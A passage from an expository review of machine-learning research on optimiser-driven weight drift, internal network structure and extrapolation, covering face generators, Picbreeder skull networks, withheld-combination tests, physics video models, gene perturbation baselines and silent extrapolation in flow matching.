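The same result holds for the eye generator if the lit pixel stays in one place. Within each kernel, every pixel has the same curvature, which is proportional to the total squared size of the other kernel. Adam therefore minimises the sum of the two kernels' lengths (the square roots of their total squared sizes). That sum is lowest when the kernels are equally strong at every frequency, which is again the balanced solution. So replacing SGD with Adam does not fix the toy models, at least if the running average is long.

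Adam changes the speed of the drift, though. If the running average changes slowly enough, each Adam step shrinks the difference a − b by a fraction of about r²/(2ab), where r is the learning rate. The size of the noise doesn't affect this fraction because Adam divides by it. With r = 0.001 and ab = 1, the difference takes about 1.4 million steps to halve. If the weights are near 0.1, so that ab = 0.01, it takes only about 14,000. This estimate is too crude to apply to a real network, but it shows how much the speed depends on the size of the weights.

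The choice of optimiser can also matter a great deal when no mechanism changes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested how well nine optimisers could recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from so few measurements that infinitely many matrices fitted them. Four of the optimisers, including gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo, respect the problem's rotation symmetry, meaning that rotating the initial weights does not change the matrix they find. All four had average errors below 0.3 at their best learning rates. The other five, including Adam, treat each weight separately and did worse, with Adam's error between 0.56 and 0.58.

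Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed exactly the same function but had rotated internal weights. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end the matrices that control attention differed by 56%. Gradient descent keeps such copies identical apart from rounding error. These experiments count against the idea that the choice of optimiser makes no difference once the data and architecture are fixed, though they do not test interventions.

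### Which losses keep the noise going

As in the two-number model, the drift stops if a network fits every training example exactly. Ziyin and colleagues (2024) argue that this case is irrelevant for large language models, because the amount of training text far exceeds the size of the models.

For image generators, whether the drift happens depends on the loss. A diffusion model receives a noisy image and predicts the clean one. Several clean images could have led to the same noisy image, so even the best possible prediction is wrong on individual examples. Because these errors never disappear, diffusion training is a good candidate for drift.

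In a VAE, the decoder rebuilds an image from a code that contains random noise and usually lacks some of the image's detail, so errors persist in VAEs too. The errors are smaller if the loss puts little weight on keeping the codes close to the prior, because the encoder can then make the codes very precise.

It is harder to judge whether the drift happens in GANs, because the generator has no target image and gets its gradient from the discriminator. In the ideal final state, the discriminator cannot distinguish real images from generated ones, and the gradient vanishes for every example. Training rarely reaches that state in practice, so some noise usually remains, but it does not resemble the fixed random error in the two-number model.

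### What a real layer leaves free

Persistent noise is therefore common, but drift harms extrapolation only if it moves the weights in a direction that changes the response to an intervention. Real layers have far fewer such directions than the eye generator does.

In the eye generator, one kernel can become stronger at any frequency while the other becomes weaker to compensate. Both kernels are as large as the image, so a 32 × 32 image gives 1,024 free numbers, one for each frequency.

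Practical convolution layers use small kernels, often only a few pixels wide, which alone removes most of the weights' freedom to drift. Two one-dimensional kernels with m and n entries, applied in turn, act like a single kernel with m + n − 1 entries, all of which the data determine. The two kernels have m + n entries between them, so apart from special cases only one number remains free, their relative scale. A few entirely different pairs may also fit, but the weights cannot drift to them without passing through worse fits.

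If two consecutive layers have several channels and no nonlinearity between them, the first can also mix its channels in any invertible way and the second can undo the mixing. This is harmless if the intervention stretches all the channels equally, because the order of mixing and stretching doesn't change the result. It matters only for interventions on selected channels, such as the ones that control hair.

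A ReLU between the layers also removes the mixing, leaving only the harmless scale of each channel. The law of balance therefore gives no reason to expect stretching to go wrong in a ReLU network. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, restrict the weights further. *Transformative or Conservative?* proves that for ReLU blocks joined by skip connections, gradient flow conserves no quantity that depends only on the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next.

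These counts include only directions that are flat for every possible dataset, but a large network trained on particular data has others. For example, two channels may compute the same thing, so one can replace the other. A ReLU whose input is nearly always positive also behaves almost like a linear layer. Li and colleagues' theory covers drift along any smooth set of best fits, whether or not the set comes from a symmetry.

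Approximate symmetries can also cause drift. Ziyin and colleagues (2024) tested networks with a tanh nonlinearity, which lack the full symmetry of a linear network. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the hidden layers still matched the linear theory well, whereas gradient descent without noise produced a very different structure. Results were similar for ReLU and two other nonlinearities. Noise can therefore change the internal structure of a nonlinear network, but they did not test whether the new structure extrapolates better or worse.

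### Stretching the layers of a face generator

Besserve and colleagues looked for the predicted damage in generators trained on CelebA photographs. Their main model was a VAE whose decoder had four convolution layers, which they called coarse, intermediate, fine and image level. The number of channels fell from 128 near the latent code to 16 before the three colour channels, while the feature maps grew from 8 to 64 pixels wide. They trained the model with Adam in batches of 64 images.

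They stretched all the maps in one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5 and ran the remaining layers to produce a picture. They then compared the result with the original picture stretched by the same factor.

After 10,000 training iterations, stretching the intermediate layer moved the eyes apart but mostly kept their size, as in the ideal eye generator. Stretching the fine layer caused slight vertical artefacts. After 50,000 iterations, stretching the fine layer produced clearly worse pictures, with stronger periodic interference patterns like those of the wrong kernel pair in the eye generator. The average squared difference from the stretched picture also grew as training went on.

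Besserve and colleagues interpret this as drift. They suggest that the intermediate layer held up better because it has more channels, which gives training many parallel routes and leaves each channel less free to drift. But the layers also differ in resolution and distance from the output. Training the same network with different numbers of channels in the fine layer would separate these explanations.

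They also trained a VAE by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that penalised dependence between layers at the intermediate, fine and image levels. The error at the fine layer grew much less than with ordinary training alone, and at 50,000 iterations the differences from the stretched picture were more localised.

In a further experiment, stretching only the intermediate-layer channels that control the eyes produced faces with disproportionate eyes, as in a cartoon. This is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that stretching the whole layer mostly preserved the size of the eyes. The intermediate layer may not separate position from shape as cleanly as it appeared to in the first pictures.

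### How far the face experiments support the drift

The theory of drift predicts the decline at the fine layer, and the penalty helped as hoped. But Besserve and colleagues tracked the error in the pictures and did not measure whether successive kernels became equally strong, which would have shown the drift itself. They also used Adam, not SGD. The work of Li and colleagues makes a similar drift plausible under Adam, but the ReLU argument suggests that it would mostly change the scale of each channel, which cannot produce interference patterns.

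The growing error could have other causes. Longer training may make the VAE's pictures sharper, and in sharp pictures a small misalignment causes larger pixel differences. The fine layer may also learn patterns that rely on the exact spacing between neighbouring pixels, which stretching disrupts. The penalty could reduce either problem by making the kernels smoother, without preventing any drift. Comparing it with a different smoothing penalty would help rule this out.

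The reference picture is a problem too. Stretching a photograph widens the eyes as well as the gap between them, so it doesn't show what people would look like if their eyes were only further apart. When the intermediate layer does best, by moving the eyes apart without widening them, the comparison counts the result as an error. The comparison is fairer for the fine layer, where each feature covers only a few pixels and its own width matters less.

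Besserve and colleagues also measured independence directly, using the spectral density ratio between each filter and the map it acts on. In the decoder, the most common values were close to 1 at every layer they examined. In the encoder, which has layers of the same sizes in reverse order, the values were much more spread out, especially in the layers closest to the image. They had expected this difference because reversing a process with independent mechanisms generally produces stages that depend on each other.

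This result is some evidence against the drift. If training had made successive kernels equally strong, the decoder's ratios should mostly be above 1. Ordinary training seems to have preserved much of the independence, which is closer to what the second view would predict. But a ratio near 1 does not guarantee correct extrapolation, and the encoder may differ simply because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, which gives any encoder filter that strongly favours or suppresses those frequencies a ratio far from 1.

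A more direct test would record the strengths of successive kernels throughout training and vary the conditions that should control the drift. Larger batches should slow the drift with SGD but matter much less with Adam, where halving the learning rate should cut the drift per step to about a quarter. If the interference patterns appeared just as early under all these conditions, drift would be an unlikely cause.

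## Does a network's internal structure matter when its output is right?

The toy models can respond differently to a change in one of their stages even when they fit the data equally well. The position paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose internal differences are easy to see. They have the same architecture and draw almost exactly the same picture of a skull, but people bred one over many generations and gradient descent trained the other.

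### Networks that draw a single picture

Each network is a compositional pattern-producing network that colours one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Its hidden units apply different functions, including the sine, which produces repeating patterns, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which has the same value at x and −x. A unit that applies a Gaussian to x therefore produces a pattern whose left and right halves mirror each other.

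The finished picture shows the network's response to every pixel it can receive. Each hidden unit has one value per pixel, so it can also be drawn as a picture, called a map. Together, the maps show how the network builds its output. Nobody can see this process as completely in a large model.

The bred networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site then mutated the parents' networks, and crossed them if there was more than one, to make the next 15. Its algorithm, NEAT, began with very small networks and occasionally added units and connections. The site set no target, and visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical first, then face-like, then skull-like.

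Picbreeder's design also made orderly pictures more likely. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which rebuilds the site with AI models choosing the pictures, notes that the brightness unit in the first random networks fed into hue and saturation. Colours therefore tended to follow shapes from the start.

### The same skull, bred and trained

The bred skull network has irregular wiring, with many connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues kept this wiring and trained it from new random weights, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture. So they converted the network into an ordinary layered one, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Where a connection skipped layers, they added units that pass its value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same computation.

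They then gave this layered architecture new random weights and trained it to match the colours of the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked the same. The bred solution is one setting of the same weights, so it was available to gradient descent.

The two networks' internal maps look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its maps are distinct, and the rest are copies passed from layer to layer. The trained network has many more distinct maps, often with fine, irregular patterns, and their left and right halves do not match until the output layer.

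Kumar and colleagues also used *weight sweeps*, in which they varied one weight and watched how the picture changed. One weight in the bred network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Most of the changes keep the picture symmetrical and recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the picture and nearly always break its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it splits one concept into separate pieces, such as a left half and a right half with little in common, and entangled because it mixes concepts that should be independent. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this structure, including in large models, and that the structure harms generalisation, creativity and later learning.

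The butterfly and apple networks show the same contrast. In the bred apple network, the stem, the body and the background are separate, and one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained network, weights that change the apple's size also alter its stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background. Training layered networks that used only ReLU units did not help. Their maps of the skull show recognisable skull shapes covered with irregular fine patterns, which cancel out in the final picture.

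Swinging the apple's stem, like stretching the first kernel of the eye generator, changes one feature and leaves the others alone. But no real process produced the apple, so there is no correct answer to compare with. A sweep can therefore show that a change looks sensible to people, but not that the network has found a true mechanism.

### How fair is the comparison?

A concept can be spread over several units, so that no single map shows it. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested whether the trained network would look as orderly as the bred one if its maps were combined differently. They recombined each layer's maps by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. The recombined maps looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the bred network's. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping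 a single weight after a random rotation of the layer. The bred network still produced sensible variations, and the trained one still produced distortions.

Symmetry gives a further reason to doubt this objection. Adding or subtracting symmetrical pictures always gives another symmetrical picture, so if a layer contained only symmetrical maps, no recombination could make them look lopsided. However, the skull is not perfectly symmetrical, so a well-organised layer might contain many symmetrical maps and a few lopsided ones. Mixing those could make every map look lopsided, and principal component analysis would not necessarily separate them, because it is not designed to find symmetry. A better test would be to count how many independent symmetrical pictures one can make by adding and subtracting the maps in a layer.

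The published sweeps were also selected. Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps that showed each network at its best while still being typical of most of its weights, and they released all the others online. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, avoided selection by changing every non-zero weight in turn and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. They tested trained networks from which three standard pruning methods had removed many of the weights. For the skull, the butterfly and the apple, no weights passed.

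But this score is crude. A weight would pass if it had no effect on the picture, or if it changed the picture greatly but left a recognisable skull. Pruning may also make a network more fragile, because the output depends more on each remaining weight. The zeros support the impression from the published sweeps, but they do not show how an unpruned network would score.

The two networks also had different histories. Nearly every picture Picbreeder's visitors saw came from a mutated version of an earlier network, and a network whose mutations gave attractive variations was likely to have more descendants. A weight sweep is much like a series of mutations, so breeding had favoured networks that do well on this test. Training by gradient descent included no information about how the picture should change when the weights changed.

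The visitors supplied a lot of that information. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th generations, and with 15 pictures per generation, visitors could have looked at up to 540 pictures by the 36th. The rejected pictures were also examples, and visitors' choices showed which variations made sense, yet Kumar and colleagues find it surprising that the bred networks separated concepts without extensive examples of them varying. If data and architecture matter most, this information is the obvious explanation for the bred network's advantage. Its history resembles training with interventions, whereas the other network was trained on only one finished picture.

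The target image also matters. The bred network produced the skull image, so an orderly solution exists. This makes it more striking that gradient descent didn't find one, but a photograph may have no comparably simple solution. After removing units that duplicated one another, Do and colleagues found partly symmetrical maps in networks trained on pictures from outside Picbreeder, though the results were weaker for scenes with varied backgrounds.

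Training on more pictures might help a network learn what they have in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this with two skulls, then four, then eight, but leave the experiment to future work. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three targets, the orderly structure they had found with single pictures disappeared. They think this is because each target needs a different number of layers. Three targets are too few to show what would happen with thousands of skulls.

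Generators trained on many images can have more orderly controls than the skull network does, as in the earlier examples of Besserve and colleagues' edits to hair colour and Park and colleagues' images of women with hats. These results show that gradient training towards a fixed objective can produce some useful separation. They do not show that most of the weights in such models are well organised, because both teams looked for particular controls.

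### The step to large models

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues see these as signs that the models had learned one skill in several separate pieces.

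A simpler explanation for the thumbs is that the model may draw ape hands less well, since pictures of them are much rarer than pictures of human hands. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that its different methods of adding may have merged, but that better coverage of the same fractured structure could also explain the improvement.

This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone. Inconsistent answers are evidence of fracture, but consistent answers are not evidence against it, because the skull network also gives the right output everywhere. Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did arithmetic with many narrow rules instead of one general method. But training towards a fixed objective did not necessarily cause this, and these studies have no bred language model for comparison.

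### Why the drift cannot explain the skull

Kumar and colleagues use "conventional SGD" to mean training a fixed architecture towards a single fixed objective, and they expect other methods to have similar problems under the same conditions. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, who ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals that people had bred, which suggests that evolution alone does not guarantee an orderly structure.

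Kumar and colleagues think the difference comes from the order of learning. The bred skull inherited symmetry from its ancestors, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture, and the network learned the two halves separately. To merge them, the network would have to be reorganised, which wouldn't lower the loss if the picture is already right.

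Besserve and colleagues describe a different process, in which drift spoils a model that already fits the data. In the skull experiment, the problem arises earlier, while the network is still learning to fit the data.

The skull experiment also had no minibatch noise. Kumar and colleagues call their method SGD, but the appendix states that they used every pixel at every step. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment with Adam in *Are UFOs Real?*, again using every pixel at each of 50,000 steps. Their trained network had the same irregular, asymmetrical maps, so minibatch noise cannot be the cause. Other sources of drift are also unlikely. The target colours were exact, so the errors largely disappeared as the fit improved, and most units used functions such as sines and Gaussians, which lack the rescaling symmetry behind the law of balance.

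In this experiment, gradient descent settled on a disorderly solution even without noise and with an orderly one available in the same architecture. This is evidence against an optimistic version of the view that gradient training favours solutions that extrapolate, but it is not evidence that SGD damages a good solution. The result is also not inevitable, since Sheppard and colleagues obtained more regular maps from some random starts, though not all, by penalising maps that a second network could not easily compress.

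The wiring explains some of the difference. Do and colleagues kept the bred network's wiring pattern, randomized the remaining weights and trained them with Adam. Many of the resulting maps were symmetrical, although the network was less orderly than the original. This makes sense because if x enters a network only through a Gaussian, every later unit is symmetrical whatever its weights. In a fully connected network, other units also receive x directly, so the two halves of a map can differ.

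The optimiser still matters, because Kumar and colleagues could not train the original wiring at all. Do and colleagues found that the best number of layers differed from picture to picture, and that orderly structure became rarer with more or fewer layers than that number. These results fit the view that architecture matters more than the optimiser, but the right architecture did not guarantee an orderly solution.

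Do and colleagues suggest that orderly solutions are hard to find because they make up a tiny share of all solutions in a wide network. This is plausible, but their formula does not prove it in general. The formula gives an upper limit on the share of orderly solutions, but for a two-layer network that limit approaches 1 as the network becomes wider, so it does not show that the share is small.

They also argue that orderly solutions lie in flatter parts of the loss, which SGD's noise should favour. If so, training the skull network on small minibatches would make it more orderly. In the diagonal model, by contrast, noise leads to the flattest solution but makes extrapolation worse.

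### Identical functions with different hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the same question mathematically. Their network has two linear layers,

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

and the hidden layer holds W₁x. Inserting an invertible matrix between the layers and undoing it, which leaves the output unchanged, can alter the hidden layer almost arbitrarily. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they found weights for which the hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

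Researchers adjusted the weights of a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. A network's answers may therefore reveal very little about how its hidden layer is organised.

The difference does not show up in ordinary test scores, because the overall function that does best on a second dataset can be divided between the two layers in many ways. Noise in the inputs does not distinguish these divisions either, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁.

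Noise in the weights does distinguish them. An error in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activity, and an error in W₁ is multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is therefore a constant plus a multiple of

|W₁X|² + |W₂|²,

where X contains all the training inputs and |·|² is the sum of squared entries. Braun and colleagues prove that, in the solutions that minimise this sum, the training data completely determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. The hidden layer can still be rotated or reflected, but it can no longer take arbitrary shapes.

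ReLU networks trained on the digits showed a similar pattern. Without noise, adding useless units, duplicating units or rescaling weights left the test error unchanged. With noise in the weights, the error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the duplicates partly averaged out.

The diagonal model is a counterexample to the idea that an orderly structure is also a good one. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, the solutions most robust to weight noise are those in which both layers contribute equally, which in a diagonal model means the balanced solution. In the earlier example with a = (1, 2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 1, 2, 2), the squared weights sum to 20 for the true pair and 18 for the balanced solution. The balanced solution is therefore less sensitive to small random errors in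 its weights, but it gives the wrong answer when an intervention shuffles the first stage.

Being robust to random changes is therefore different from responding correctly to a particular change. The bred skull network passes a third test because its variations make sense to people. A network could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### When the difference shows in behaviour

Two networks with the same outputs can also diverge when they learn something new. A short calculation, which does not come from either paper, shows why. Suppose further training changes only the output layer, W₂, and let h(x) be the activity of the last hidden layer for input x. If the output for x has an error e, one gradient step with learning rate r changes W₂ by r · e · h(x)ᵀ. (This leaves out a constant factor.) The output for another input x′ then changes by

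r · e · (h(x) · h(x′)).

When a network learns something about one input, the change carries over to another input in proportion to how similar their hidden activity is. In the bred skull network, matching pixels on the left and right have similar activity in the last hidden layer, so training it to brighten the left cheek would brighten the right cheek almost as much. In the trained network, the activity for the two pixels is less alike, so less of the change would carry over. The two networks' pictures were the same before training, but would differ after a single step.

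Shared structure can help or hinder later learning, depending on the new task. It makes it easier to learn a new skull with two larger eyes, but it can make it harder to change only one eye. Kumar and colleagues argue that orderly structure makes later learning easier, but they do not train the skull networks further to test this.

Internal structure matters most for extrapolation when someone changes a layer inside the model, as in the eye generator. The new output depends directly on how the layers divide the computation, so it can be wrong even if the output before the change was correct. An orderly division is not enough, because it must also match the real mechanisms.

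Internal structure matters less directly when a model is asked for an unseen combination. If two networks gave the same output for every possible request, their internal differences would not matter. In practice, they may give the same outputs for the training requests but different outputs for others, as Wiedemer and colleagues found when they compared an ordinary network with one built from two parts. The skull experiment cannot show whether a fractured structure causes failures on unseen requests, because training covered the whole picture.

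In a new environment, only the model's function matters if its weights stay fixed, as with unseen combinations, but if it can learn from a few new examples, its internal structure affects what else changes when it does. In the weather-station example, a model that mixes altitude with the physics of temperature can fit the Austrian data perfectly, but learning from a few Swiss examples may disturb what it had learned about the physics.

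## What models trained on shifted or intervened data do in tests

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by withholding some cases from training and comparing the model's outputs for those cases with known correct answers. Combinations of features are the simplest cases to withhold, because the training data can still contain every individual feature.

### Withheld combinations

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained convolutional networks to draw a single blurred dot at a requested position (x, y). It withheld every dot in one square region, either in the middle of the picture or in a corner. Every x and every y still occurred in training, but not every pair. The networks received x and y through separate inputs, so they did not have to discover that the two can vary independently.

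The networks still failed in the withheld region, where they usually drew several dots. Their output was close to the sum of two pictures. One was the picture they drew for the right x with a blend of all the training values of y, and the other was the picture they drew for the right y with a blend of all the values of x.

A short formula shows what went wrong. For a dot of width s, the brightness at pixel (i, j) is

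exp(−(i − x)²/2s²) · exp(−(j − y)²/2s²),

which is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one. The correct picture is the place where the stripes overlap, but the networks added what they had learned about x to what they had learned about y. Separate inputs do not prevent this, because later layers can mix them again. As Liang and colleagues note, Montero and colleagues had concluded in 2021 and 2022 that a model's ability to form new combinations depends little on how well it separates the factors.

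Adding pictures of single stripes to the training set solved the problem. The number of pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew only in proportion to the picture's width, rather than roughly as its cube, as it did with dots alone. When trained only on stripes, the network drew plus signs in the withheld region. Adding a small number of dots from elsewhere trained it to keep only the part where the two stripes overlap.

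Liang and colleagues also improved extrapolation by penalising complicated patterns in a network that first turns each coordinate into a two-dimensional pattern. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on training positions and the highest in the withheld region. Ordinary gradient training therefore did not favour the solution that extrapolates, although the architecture could express it. This is not evidence of drift, because the researchers changed the loss and not the optimiser. The comparison is also limited because the penalised network fitted the training pictures less closely.

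Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested whether variety or quantity of data matters more. They trained diffusion models on pictures of four shapes in eight colours (32 combinations). They kept the total number of pictures fixed while the training set covered 8, 16 or 24 combinations. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the withheld ones, even though each combination had fewer pictures. Adding pictures without adding combinations did not consistently raise accuracy. With 10,000 pictures and 24 combinations, the models drew every withheld combination correctly.

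They also tested something close to the independence of mechanisms. They trained a model to control size, position, shape and colour together, then requested a value outside the training range for one of these. An unfamiliar size reduced accuracy on size to 54.6% but left the other three at 100%. An unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on shape to 32.0% and on size to 79.5%, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar, and only colour stayed at 100%. The program that drew the training pictures treats position and shape as unrelated, but the model had not fully separated them. All these models used the same training method, so the results cannot show whether another optimiser would have separated them better.

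### Physical laws

Simulated videos of moving objects allow a similar test, because the simulator can provide the correct continuation. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave diffusion models the first three frames of a video and had them generate the rest. In the simplest videos, a ball moved at constant speed. The test videos included speeds and sizes outside the training range, but the law of motion was the same, so a model that had learned the law separately from the distribution of speeds would have continued these videos correctly.

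A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

The mistakes suggest that the models imitated similar training examples. After training on fast balls, a model tended to speed up slow ones. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. The mirrored videos were physically correct, but they also gave the model fast balls moving the opposite way to imitate. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

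Models did better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object, four at a time, which gives 70 possible sets, and withheld ten of these sets from training. People judged 67% of the model's videos for the withheld sets to be physically wrong when it had trained on 6 sets, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Each set added 100,000 training videos, so variety and quantity increased together. Sethi and colleagues' experiment, which kept the quantity fixed, suggests that much of the gain came from variety.

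A harder test is to change the physical law itself. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) compares a model with built-in physical structure to a less structured control on simulated fluids. Both were trained at a gravity of 1.0 and tested at 1.5. The structured model's error stayed below one ten-billionth, while the control's error rose about 33,000-fold, from 0.00003 to 1.06. Training data from a single value of gravity contain no information about what happens when gravity changes, so that information had to come from the built-in structure.

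The same work also tested electric charge. All the training particles had positive charge and circled in the same direction. For negative charges, the unstructured model consistently made the particles circle in that direction too, which was wrong, and so did larger models. The training data fit "particles circle this way" and "the charge determines the direction" equally well.

Examples from the new environment can supply the missing information even if the weights stay fixed. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a model on one mechanism at a time, then tested whether it could predict the effects of unseen pairs of mechanisms. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples of the new pair to 69.3% with 256. When the new environment had an unfamiliar rule that a gate blocks some movements, examples improved overall accuracy, but the model moved objects through the closed gate more often.

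A model may also have learned more than a wrong video shows, a possibility that *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) raises. Park and colleagues found this in image generators, where editing a model's internals produced combinations that prompting it did not.

### Gene perturbations

Cell biologists can intervene on real cells by activating or suppressing chosen genes, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple predictions. Five were foundation models, which had first been trained on large collections of cell data.

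One dataset came from experiments that activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. The main baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells.

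For example, if a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after activating A and 7 after activating B, the baseline predicts 8 after activating both. This baseline uses no data from pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

The additive prediction is hard to beat because most effects add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found reliable departures from it in only about 4% of the measurements (5,035 of 124,000). None of the deep models found these exceptions better than a baseline that always predicts untreated cells, though this is where a more flexible model should be useful. The baseline correctly flags some pairs whose joint effect is smaller than the sum, because it differs from the additive prediction wherever the separate effects are large.

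The additive baseline makes nearly the same assumption as von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, but it adds intervention effects in the measurements instead of in a hidden state. Its success is consistent with the view that making the right assumption about how interventions combine matters more than using a flexible model.

Predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that no training experiment had perturbed was harder still. None of the deep models consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction that was just the average of all the training experiments. The best method was a linear model first trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. That earlier training helped more than features learned from much larger collections of unperturbed cells, which improved predictions only slightly.

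Other researchers dispute how to measure success. Suppose an intervention raises the activity of ten out of 1,000 genes by 1. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. A model that gets those ten genes exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has an error of about 22. The second model scores worse, though it would be far more useful to a biologist looking for the genes that respond.

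Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested 13 measures on 14 datasets. Squared error and some other common measures often failed to separate good predictions from bad ones. On better-calibrated measures, the deep learning models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

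Some measures instead make predictions look too good. Cells may differ from untreated cells in similar ways whichever gene is altered, so a model can score well by predicting this shared difference without learning what each gene does. *Systema*, which presents a framework designed to correct for this, found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models beat simple baselines.

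These comparisons are weak evidence about the optimiser. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the models with their default settings as far as possible, and the deep and linear models differ in much more than how they were trained. The loss function may partly explain the weak results. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that models can collapse towards similar predictions for every intervention, and that giving more weight to the genes that respond improves the models.

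### Failing without any sign of failure

Liang and colleagues' networks failed by drawing extra dots, which are easy to notice. Other failures look normal, such as a video of a slow ball speeding up, which may be so smooth that only someone who knows the ball's true speed would see the mistake.

Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, argue that *flow matching* models are especially prone to this. In flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, the network learns a velocity v that carries random noise to a finished example, given a condition c, such as the current weather. Training pairs a noise point x₀ with a data point x₁ and moves v towards the straight-line velocity u = x₁ − x₀. An invalid condition may not disturb the path enough to be detected.

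Tsakonas and colleagues measure the disturbance by E(c), the average squared distance between v and u. They assume that changing the condition by a distance δ changes v by at most Kδ, that the length of v is at most M, and that u is constant. For a valid condition c and an invalid one c′, the difference between the two squared distances factorises:

|v(c′) − u|² − |v(c) − u|² = (v(c′) − v(c)) · (v(c′) + v(c) − 2u).

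The first factor has length at most Kδ and the second at most 2M + 2|u|, so

|E(c′) − E(c)| ≤ 2K(M + |u|)δ.

If K is small, a nearby invalid condition therefore produces almost the same E as a valid one.

The proof is correct, but it does not establish the general claim that these models extrapolate silently. It only sets an upper limit on the change in E, and this limit grows with the distance from valid conditions. Tsakonas and colleagues also do not prove that K is small, but rely on the known tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions. If M, |u| and K are all 1 and δ is 0.1, E could change by as much as 0.4, which might be easy to detect. If K is 0.1 instead, the limit is 0.04.

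Their experiments provide stronger evidence. They tested whether several scores could distinguish valid conditions from invalid ones. The scores included how far the path strays from a straight line between its endpoints, the probability the model assigns to its output, and the disagreement among three separately trained models. They also trained a model with an extra loss that makes paths deviate under invalid conditions.

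The table gives the probability that each score ranks a random invalid condition as more suspicious than a random valid one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The last column shows results for the path score on the model with the extra loss.

| Task and invalid condition | Path | Probability | Disagreement | Path, with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting movement along a spiral, from a point off it | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
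| Generating points on a spiral, given a point off it | 0.50 | 0.49 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Forecasting temperature, from a map with an artificial hotspot | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Drawing a house number, given a picture of clothing | 0.53 | 0.53 | not tested | 0.99 |
| Drawing a house number, given a Japanese character | 0.51 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.89 |

In the ordinary models, the path and the probability were almost useless as warnings. The extra loss worked well and barely affected the accuracy of the temperature forecasts.

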